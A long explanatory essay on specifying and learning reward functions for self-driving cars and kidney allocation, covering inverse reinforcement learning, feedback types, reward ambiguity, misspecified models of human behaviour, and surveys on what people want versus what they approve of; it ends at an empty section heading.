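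The rule on animals is easy to accept when a car must hit either a person or a dog, but harder to apply to small risks. Braking hard for a dog slightly endangers the people in the car behind, so strict priority for human safety would require the car to run over the dog whenever anyone was following. Most people would probably accept a very small risk to themselves to save the dog, which suggests that the reward should give human safety a greater weight, or set a limit on the risk to people, instead of ranking it strictly first.

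The ban on using personal features conflicts with many survey participants' wish to save the young. An engineer can follow the ban by leaving age out of the reward, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, but a car that gives everyone's risk the same weight can still endanger some people more than others. Hölzer points out that small children are harder for sensors to detect, and that a system may be worse at recognising groups that are rare in its training data.

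The open question about numbers also arises in everyday driving. A planner that adds up the risk to each road user has to treat a bus with forty passengers either as one road user or as forty. If it counts the bus as forty, it will add risk to a lone cyclist whenever doing so reduces each passenger's risk by more than a fortieth of that amount.

Later guidance has moved towards managing risk. Geisslinger and colleagues report that a European Commission expert group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management in its 2020 recommendations. The group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have similar protection to other road users, which favours option B in the overtaking example.

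Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, as Hölzer describes it, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the unavoidable harm is to human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics, which keeps the ban from 2017. Hölzer reads the law's general aim as minimising harm, but this leaves open whether to minimise total harm or the harm to whoever is worst off.

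### Expressing the reward in money

Expressing rewards in money, as Knox and colleagues propose, would also put a price on each way of overtaking. If a statistical life is valued at $11.6 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. If the risks in the overtaking example were risks of death, option A would cost $69.60 and option B $81.20.

Using money lets people recognise an absurd price. In the published reward where ten successful crossings make up for one collision, if a crossing is worth a dollar to the passenger, a collision would cost ten dollars, a price nobody would defend. Money also lets people compare safety with time. If the passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, waiting a minute behind the cyclist costs 33 cents, as much as a 0.03-in-a-million risk of death. The car should wait that minute if overtaking would create a greater total risk.

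If a car accepts even a small extra risk of death to save time, its behaviour implies a value for life relative to time, whether or not anyone has written that value down. Some people object to assigning life any finite value, but refusing to state the value makes it harder to criticise.

Other objections are harder to answer. If every life carries the same penalty, the car always takes option A, because its total penalty is lower. Someone who prefers B would have to add a penalty for inequality, and it is hard to see where that figure would come from.

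The dollar value of a life usually comes from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their own risk of death. In traffic, a car's passenger saves time while a cyclist bears much of the risk. Adding the time and the risk in dollars treats them as if one person had accepted the risk in exchange for the time, although the cyclist never agreed to this and receives nothing.

The price per unit of risk also can't stay constant as the risk grows. Someone might accept $11.60 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, but hardly anyone would accept $11.6 million for certain death. A designer who prices risk in money could raise the price per unit for larger risks, or cap the risk to each person regardless of payment.

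## Learning a reward from human data

Prices, limits and weights all require somebody to choose a number. The alternative is to work the numbers out from what people do and which options they pick. The case for this has four premises:

1. People cannot write down the weights that would produce the behaviour they want.
2. Their behaviour and choices carry information about those weights.
3. An algorithm can recover the weights from this information.
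4. The recovered weights are the ones the system should use.

The first three premises are claims about people and algorithms, but the last is a moral claim. It could be false even if the others were true, since an algorithm might perfectly recover the weights of careless drivers.

Most people cannot write the weights down well without help, which is enough to make learning a reward from human data attractive. In the food-and-water game that Booth and colleagues used, more than half of the trained participants ended with a reward that misdescribed a very simple task. But people did much better when Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate reward for each situation.

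In most of the methods below, a person still chooses the features, and the algorithm learns only their weights.

### Fitting a reward to choices

Suppose researchers show people two recorded merges and ask which one they prefer. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the option with the higher reward, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

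This is the logistic formula, which gives a probability of one half when the two rewards are equal. If 73% of people choose the smoother merge, the odds in its favour are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The fitted difference in reward is the natural logarithm of those odds, which is about 1. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88% and a difference of 3 to 95%.

If the smoother merge causes 2 fewer units of hard braking and is otherwise the same, each unit must have a weight of 0.5. With many comparisons between merges that differ in several ways, a program can fit all the weights together by searching for those that make the recorded choices most probable. A neural network can also replace the weighted sum, and researchers then call it a reward model.

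The formula measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. If one merge is only slightly smoother but everyone can see that it is, nearly everyone will choose it and the fitted difference will be large. A figure of 73% could also mean either that each person chooses the smoother merge about three times in four, or that 73% of people always choose it and the rest never do. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so it treats disagreement between people as if it were noise.

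### Choosing who gets a kidney

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took this method from a survey to a working algorithm in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange looks for swaps in which each donor gives to another pair's patient. Often several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants but leave different patients without one. Many exchanges use weights to help decide, and a committee usually sets them.

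The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought and ought not to consider. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the survey had mentioned age as an example. They named behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, 53 times as something to consider and 5 times as something to ignore. For health problems unrelated to the kidneys, the counts were 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, well behind these. Most participants did not find race an acceptable factor, so the researchers left it out.

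The researchers used the top three characteristics to create eight fictional patients. They showed all 28 possible pairs to 289 other people, who chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. This produced 8,092 choices.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
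| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The weights come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Under the fitted weights, people would choose the patient in the top row over the one in the second row 81% of the time (1/1.236). This is equivalent to the logistic formula, with each weight equal to exp(reward).

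Taking logarithms therefore turns the weights back into rewards. Compared with the patient in the top row, being 70 lowers the reward by 2.7, heavy drinking by 2.3 and skin cancer by 1.4. If these losses added up, the patient in the bottom row would have a weight of 0.0017. The fitted value is 0.0028, so a weighted sum of the three features is close but gives slightly too little weight to people with several disadvantages. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) later modelled the same choices with weighted sums, partly because a single score for each patient does not show how much the participants disagreed.

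Freedman and colleagues then changed the matching algorithm. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with that many transplants whose patients have the highest total weight. They used the weights only to break ties because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients, such as two from the top row against three from the second.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each version of the algorithm. Both versions matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard one matched every type of patient at about that rate, but the new one matched patients from the top row nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row. The weights made little difference except for pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

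The researchers also replaced the fitted weights with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the patients in the same order. The results barely changed, so the algorithm had relied on the survey's ranking of the patients and hardly at all on the sizes of the weights.

People's choices show how they rank options much more reliably than how much more they value one option than another. A ranking is enough for a system that only needs to break ties, but a car trades seconds against braking at every merge, so it also needs to know how much each matters. Freedman and colleagues warn that their weights of 1 and 0.236 do not mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second. They call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange, where patients, donors and doctors should have a say.

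### Inferring weights from recorded driving

The way people drive reveals something about how much weight they give to different considerations, without anyone having to ask them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, reversing the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward.

Real drivers are inconsistent, which makes it hard to learn the reward weights in the obvious way, by looking for weights under which every recorded drive is the best possible one. If the same person takes the early gap on Monday and the late gap on Tuesday, both can be best only if they tie exactly. Setting every weight to zero would make all drives tie, but it wouldn't explain any of the drivers' choices.

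The most common solution comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that drivers are more likely to take a trajectory the higher its return:

probability of a trajectory = exp(its return) / sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories

Each extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. With only two possible trajectories, this is the logistic formula again. The program then searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The method is called "maximum entropy" because, of the many probability distributions that would match the average features of the recorded drives, this exponential one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no further preferences between trajectories.

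The merging car from the beginning shows how this works. Let each second saved be worth v points and each unit of hard braking cost w points. At the first junction, going early saves 6 seconds and causes 2 extra units of braking. At the second, it saves 6 seconds and causes 1 extra unit. Suppose that in a set of recordings, 73% of drivers wait at the first junction and 88% go early at the second. The differences in return must then be 1 and 2:

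first junction: 2w − 6v = 1
second junction: 6v − w = 2

Adding the two equations gives w = 3, and then v = 5/6. These drivers give one unit of braking the same weight as 3.6 seconds.

With thousands of trajectories, the program has to find the weights by repeated adjustment. It might start with v = 1 and w = 2. Under these weights, 88% of drivers would go early at the first junction, and they would force 2.8 units of braking on average. The recorded drivers forced only about 1.5, so the program raises the penalty for braking and recalculates. It stops when the predicted average of every feature matches the recorded one.

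Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs they had tracked by GPS for more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They converted the fitted weights to seconds and found, for instance, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each stretch of road, on top of the driving time.

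They then predicted 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for the fastest route according to a simple estimate of travel time. The algorithm had therefore extracted some information from the drivers' choices beyond a wish to save time. However, the test measures only the accuracy of the predictions, and quite different weights might have predicted the routes equally well.

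Sun and colleagues used the same kind of method to fit their courtesy weight to lane changes in California. Adding this weight greatly changed the other weights.

### Corrections, interventions and brain signals

People can also give feedback while a car is driving itself.

| Feedback | What the person does | What it can reveal | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives the car | A complete way of driving, habits included | Which parts of it the driver cares about |
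| Comparison | Picks one of two drives | A preference, even between manoeuvres the person could not perform | Which feature decided it |
| Correction | Adjusts the car's path | The direction in which the car should change | Which of the resulting changes the person wanted |
| Intervention | Takes over from the car | Behaviour the person will not tolerate | Whether they like what they let pass |

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, studied corrections with a steering wheel. The standard method compares the features of the path the car had planned with those of the path after the correction:

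new weights = old weights + step size × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

Suppose a passenger steers away from traffic cones. The car ends up 2 units further from the cones but also 1 unit further from the centre of its lane. With a step size of 1, the method adds 2 to the weight for distance from cones and 1 to that for distance from the lane centre. This raises the reward for driving off-centre even on an empty road, which the passenger never wanted.

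Abi Nader and colleagues let people explain their corrections as they steer, for instance by saying "Stay far from the cones!" A language model estimates which features the remark is about and how much their weights should change, and attaches a confidence level to that estimate. The program combines the estimate with the correction itself, relying more on the correction when the remark is vague.

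In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with both corrections and language, and 0.59 with corrections alone. Most of the improvement came from the language. In the hardest scene, a version that updated the weights from the language model's estimate alone did just as well, although the language model still received a description of what the steering had changed.

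In a study with 15 non-experts, real people gave less tidy feedback, such as "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any feature. Combining the two kinds of feedback gave a lower error than using either alone, and participants ranked the combination highest. But the researchers had shown participants the driving style to teach, so the study tested whether people can communicate a given preference. It did not test whether the method would find a preference they had not put into words.

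Interventions take less effort because the person only has to act when something is about to go wrong. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed a human supervisor a simulated car's predicted path, and the supervisor took over with a gamepad if the path led to a crash or off the road. The program treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the car's, both at that moment and at the next four predicted positions. It trains the policy directly on these preferences, without fitting a reward.

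The person controlled the car for 2,900 of its 10,000 training steps, and the trained car completed 76% of its test drives. A car trained to copy 20,000 steps of the person's driving completed none. Copying often fails because a good driver seldom gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

The gap does not mean that interventions always beat demonstrations. Other programs that learned from interventions completed between 1% and 46% of the drives, and the one at 1% had used more than twice as much human control, so the method matters as much as the kind of feedback. Cai and colleagues also measured success by whether the car arrived, and the supervisor was watching for accidents. A supervisor who does not intervene when the car squeezes into tight spaces may approve of the behaviour or may not think it serious enough to take control.

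Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, tried to avoid asking people for feedback. They recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator and measured the response that occurs roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event, such as the car in front braking suddenly. They trained a neural network to predict from the camera image whether this response would be strong, and added a penalty to a self-driving car's reward whenever the network predicted that it would be. They report that the car became better at avoiding collisions.

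The driver produces the signal without any effort, but it shows only that something was surprising, so a pleasant surprise might count against the car too. The researchers also had to choose by hand how to weight the penalty learned from brain signals relative to the handwritten terms for collisions, idling and following distance, and they set the weight to −1.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

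The claim that an algorithm can recover people's weights faces a basic objection, known since researchers first defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). People can do the same thing for different reasons, so observers can often explain their behaviour in several ways (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight leaves the best drive unchanged, as does the harmless kind of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described. An observer cannot tell whether a perfect driver's reward includes such a shaping term, but a car would drive the same way with or without it.

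Other cases are more serious. As with the Californian lane changes, a driver who leaves a large gap may be considerate or merely afraid of a collision. Suppose a self-driving car receives confirmation from the car behind that it will brake in time. The self-driving car will then take the small gap if it learned only to avoid collisions, but will still wait for the large one if it learned to be considerate.

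The standard response to this ambiguity is to observe people in more situations. In the merging example, countless pairs of values fit the first junction, including v = 0 with w = 0.5 and v = 1 with w = 3.5, but only one pair fits both junctions. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 proof that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

Learning a reward from recorded behaviour works only if different motives would lead people to act differently in the recorded situations. To distinguish fear of a collision from consideration for others, researchers need cases in which drivers knew that nobody could hit them and had to decide whether to push in. Ordinary traffic recordings contain few such cases. Researchers can invent them for a survey, which is a good reason to use survey comparisons alongside recordings.

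How much the ambiguity matters also depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate point out that any reward that reproduces a driver's behaviour is enough for imitating the driver, but someone who wants to know what the driver values, for use in new situations, needs the right one.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper problem, which observing people in more situations cannot solve. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the *planner*, a function that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of a person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

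Suppose a driver always cuts into small gaps. Each of these explanations fits:

- The driver wants to save time and is good at it.
- The driver wants to be considerate but misjudges distances.
- The driver wants nothing at all and cuts in from pure habit.
- The driver wants to lose as much time as possible and gets everything exactly backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Watching the driver at a thousand more junctions does not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover them. They also show that whatever a system then does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

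Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the same data, would give the wrong answer here, even though the last two explanations seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. The driver who gets everything backwards needs a program only slightly longer than the ordinary driver's, with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The driver who acts from habit probably needs a shorter program than the ordinary driver, because a realistic account of human error has to include many separate biases and the strength of each.

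They conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They still see some hope, because people often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes. People must therefore already share assumptions of this kind, and researchers could try to write them down.

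For much of driving, the assumptions are easy to supply. Drivers clearly don't want to crash, so a program can count crashes as errors. The assumptions are harder to supply for contested behaviour. Drivers in dense traffic, for example, typically keep a shorter gap than the German road authorities recommend. If a program treats the shorter gap as a preference, it will infer that drivers accept the extra risk to make progress. If it treats the gap as a mistake, it will infer that they want more safety than they achieve. Both readings fit the same recordings, and people who disagree about how cars should drive may well disagree about which reading is right.

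Asking drivers about their motives does not fully solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that a program has to interpret. It has to assume that drivers understand their own motives and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values change even with the order of the questions. Still, the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much weaker, and easier to defend, than the assumption that everything they do is deliberate.

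### When the model of the person is wrong

Most programs model people as pursuing their reward with random errors, as in the exponential formula, but real errors are often systematic. For instance, people give too much weight to the near future and overestimate their control over chance events.

A systematic error in the human data carries over into the fitted weights. Suppose a driver thinks that one unit of someone else's braking matters as much as 6 seconds, but notices only half of the braking she causes. At the first junction, she believes that going early causes 1 unit of braking, when it actually causes 2. Going early also saves her 6 seconds, so she rates the two gaps equally. If the weights are fitted as though she notices all the braking, a unit will be valued at 3 seconds. A car with that weight will give other people's braking half the importance she intends.

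The program can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a driver took a small gap because a lorry hid a larger one, the program may wrongly infer that she rejected the larger gap. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, a program with the wrong list of options moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people, whose true rewards they knew, to measure how much a wrong model of human bias harms reward learning. When the program treated systematic biases as random mistakes, its estimate of a person's rewards was sometimes worse than its initial guess.

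They also found that a bias can help a program learn a person's preferences if the program knows about the bias. One of their simulated drivers plans far ahead and drives the same way whether they care about speed a lot or a little, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. Sensible behaviour therefore doesn't always carry information about preferences. In these simulations, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

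No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a discouraging and a more hopeful answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging answer is a proof that when actions can vary continuously, as steering does, a tiny difference between the model and the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward weights. For any set of recordings, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones.

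This person is very contrived. They deviate from the model only at the precise actions that happen to be in the recordings, and hardly at all at actions right next to them. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption that rules such people out. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. They can then prove a limit on the error:

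average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between model and person

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wang and colleagues also used for courtesy. The number c describes how precisely the person's behaviour identifies one set of weights. Halving the difference between the model and the person halves the limit on the error, so a more accurate model of the person reliably produces a better reward. But if c is small, because many weights would explain the behaviour almost equally well, the limit can be too high to be useful. The assumption can also fail, as it does in a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe.

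They also tested the idea on 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect play estimated the pad's location incorrectly. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more accurate, its estimate steadily improved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

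These findings are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, because treating a systematic bias as noise is a sizeable error. Together they are reasonable evidence that an algorithm can recover roughly what people want if it starts from a roughly correct account of the mistakes they make. Skalse and Abate are less confident that such accounts will be easy to obtain, and report that an attempt to learn people's biases from data, instead of assuming them, ran into serious practical difficulties.

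The lander experiment was also an easy case. The program had to infer a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers could check the answer because they had put the pad there. Chan and colleagues used simulated people so that they could check their answers too, since nobody has direct access to a real person's reward. A team that infers how much drivers care about the car behind can test whether its weights predict the next merge, but it has no true values to compare them with.

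## What people do, what they want and what they approve of

Even a team that could recover people's weights perfectly would have to decide which weights to recover. A commuter might push into small gaps when she drives, want a robotaxi to leave more room when she is the passenger, and believe that every car ought to let others in. Recordings of her driving show what she does, her ratings of robotaxis show what she wants as a user, and her opinion about how all cars should drive shows what she approves of as a citizen. Because these often differ, engineers can't just fit a reward to whichever is cheapest to collect.

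### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Engineers have often assumed that passengers want a car to drive the way they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. In the second, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was among the four. They also changed the scenery and task order, and smoothed out steering wobbles that might have given it away.

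They then gave every style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to other cars and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (t = −2.58, p = 0.012), but on each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they considered closest to theirs. The score of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the score of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with the score of their real style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving, while random guessing among four styles would fail 75% of the time. One student complained during a replay of their own lane change that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

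The p-value makes the evidence for a more defensive preference look stronger than it is. The test treated about 60 choices from only 15 students as independent data points. Six students never preferred a different style to their own, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, several students had driven more defensively than the car meant to be defensive, so the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Because the study offered only four styles, it also could not show which style the students would ideally have wanted.

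Later studies have mixed results. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) reports a survey of 352 people about how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive. Most wanted the car to drive like them but less aggressively, while those who trusted the technology wanted it to match their own driving. Respondents compared the car with their own description of their driving, so those who wanted something different did so knowingly, unlike most of the students in the simulator.

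Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, cite several studies in which drivers preferred a style like their own. But when they measured 62 German drivers on real roads, the drivers' questionnaire answers only modestly matched how they drove. The simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) supports the idea that people like whatever style they believe is theirs, which would fit both findings.

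In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) built a program that can copy a driver's style and make the copy more cautious, and tested it on 24 people in a simulator. How much people wanted a car that drove like them depended on their personality, on how similar they thought its driving was to their own, and on whether they tended to drive fast, so no single correction, such as making every copy a little more cautious, would suit everyone.

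In the merging example, the commuter might drive as if one unit of a stranger's braking were worth 2 seconds, but want to be driven as if it were worth 4. At the first junction, where the two gaps tie at 3 seconds, a car that copied her driving would take the early gap although she would want it to wait. At the second, where they tie at 6 seconds, the same car would do what she wanted. She isn't necessarily confused about her own values. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control.

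### What people approve of and what they would buy

A passenger who likes plenty of room may be thinking only of her own comfort, so her ratings are a poor guide to how the car should treat other people. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people what a car should do and what they would buy. In six online surveys of US residents, they described a self-driving car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

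| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| What is the most moral programming, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths)? | Median 85 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a family member to minimise deaths? | Median 19 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy one that protects its passengers at all costs? | Median 50 out of 100 |
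| How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths? | Median 21 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy one without such a rule? | Median 59 out of 100 |

Approval depended on the number of lives at stake. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. In another of the surveys, respondents divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

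People can approve of something they would not do voluntarily without contradicting themselves. Many support a tax but would never send the government extra money. However, supporters of a tax usually accept that it should be compulsory, whereas these respondents were reluctant to have the sacrifice required by law. Even when it would save ten people, their average agreement with enforcing it was below the midpoint of the scale. An engineer could therefore reach different designs from the same population's answers, depending on the question. People rate a car that minimises deaths as more moral, but they would rather buy one that protects its passengers and would rather leave the matter to the market than regulate it.

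Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths overall by putting people off using them. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people would die if everyone drove themselves, 20 if everyone used self-driving cars that protect their passengers, and 19 if everyone used self-driving cars that minimise deaths. If 60% of people adopt the passenger-protecting cars and the rest drive themselves, 52 people die (40% of 100 plus 60% of 20). If the law allows only the cars that minimise deaths and just 20% of people adopt them, about 84 die (80% of 100 plus 20% of 19).

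In a commentary on *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that its surveys encouraged respondents to think like passengers. Someone who also imagined being a pedestrian might remember that other people's passenger-protecting cars would endanger them. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants decided as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Their preferred action depended strongly on their role, and they tended to protect themselves even when this clearly meant more deaths. The more lives were at stake, the more they preferred to minimise deaths. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants were merely giving socially acceptable answers.

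These experiments confirm that self-interest affects what people want a car to do, but they don't directly replicate the finding about buying. The original surveys also measured stated intentions in 2015, when few people had any experience of self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap might not last. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and they may care more about the fare and the waiting time than about how the car would behave in a crash that will almost certainly never happen.

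### Whether people give the same answer twice

Engineers usually collect evidence once, whichever kind they choose. For their kidney-exchange algorithm, Freedman and colleagues used the choices of people who saw each pair of patients only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if the same people saw the same patients again.

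In the larger of the two studies, participants compared 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the kidney, had one elderly dependent and had waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours.

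When one patient had a clear advantage, people chose the same one at least 99% of the time. For the three difficult pairs, they went against their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. Carelessness does not seem to explain these changes, because people took longer over the answers that differed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

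Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. The predictions matched on 79.6% of the pairs when two models were of the same person, and on 73.4% when they were of different people. These figures understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model had far less data than the models used to compare different people. When they fitted models to single sessions of an artificial decision-maker that never changed its rule, the predictions matched on only 88.6% of the pairs. The 9-point difference between 88.6% and 79.6% is a better guide to how much people's decisions varied between sessions.

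Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and again did so more often when the choice was difficult. Neural networks fitted to each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models than for people who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

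### What instability does to a fitted weight

Some inconsistency is harmless, because the logistic formula already allows for wavering between nearly equal options. If a person's weights stay the same and only their answers fluctuate, collecting more answers will average this out. Asking each question only once is still risky, because a single answer doesn't show whether the choice is firm or one the person would reverse tomorrow.

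Averaging works badly when the weights change. Suppose a man answers as if one unit of braking were worth 2 seconds in the first week and 8 in the second. He would go early at both junctions in the first week and wait at both in the second. If a program averages the two weights, it gets 5, and the car waits at the first junction and goes early at the second, a combination he did not want in either week.

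Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers deserve more weight, or they may have been tired, which is a reason to prefer the earlier ones. The recorded choices fit both explanations, so they don't show whether a system should use only the latest answers. This is again the problem of telling a preference from a mistake.

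Avoiding difficult questions would not help much either. To find out whether someone values a unit of braking at more or less than 3 seconds, researchers have to ask about junctions where the two gaps nearly tie at that value. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close comparisons reveal the most about a person's weights but also get the least stable answers. Some programs use active learning, which means they choose each new question based on how much the answer should reveal. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's value depends on how much people's answers vary and on whether the program's assumptions about their preferences are right.

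### How people reason about kidneys

People's explanations of their choices suggest that those assumptions often fail. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Many participants said that assigning weights to features was closest to how they decided, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

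Their reasoning often differed from a weighted sum. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, when they thought the danger from dialysis became serious. Some features mattered only in combination, for instance when a participant gave priority to parents only if their children were young.

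A weighted sum can misrepresent such a person even if they never change their mind. Suppose someone gives 2 points for having any dependents and nothing extra for having more than one. The best-fitting straight line through their values for zero, one and two dependents adds 1 point per dependent, which is half what they give for the first and 1 point too many for the second.

Better models of how people decide can fix this. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that first learn how each person simplifies each feature of a choice, for example by applying a threshold, and then combine the simplified features to predict the decision. When people chose who should receive a kidney, these models predicted their decisions at least as well as earlier models did, and people can read the models' rules.

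Changing and uncertain opinions are harder to deal with. In the interviews, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements. One participant first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then realised that they might indicate quality of life after the transplant. A survey taken before the interview would have recorded the view that this participant gave up after a few minutes' thought.

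People also gave weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. If a doctor could establish that a patient would never drink again, only the second reason would remain. We can't tell from a single negative weight for past drinking which patients it should still apply to.

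### Whether people's preferences have authority

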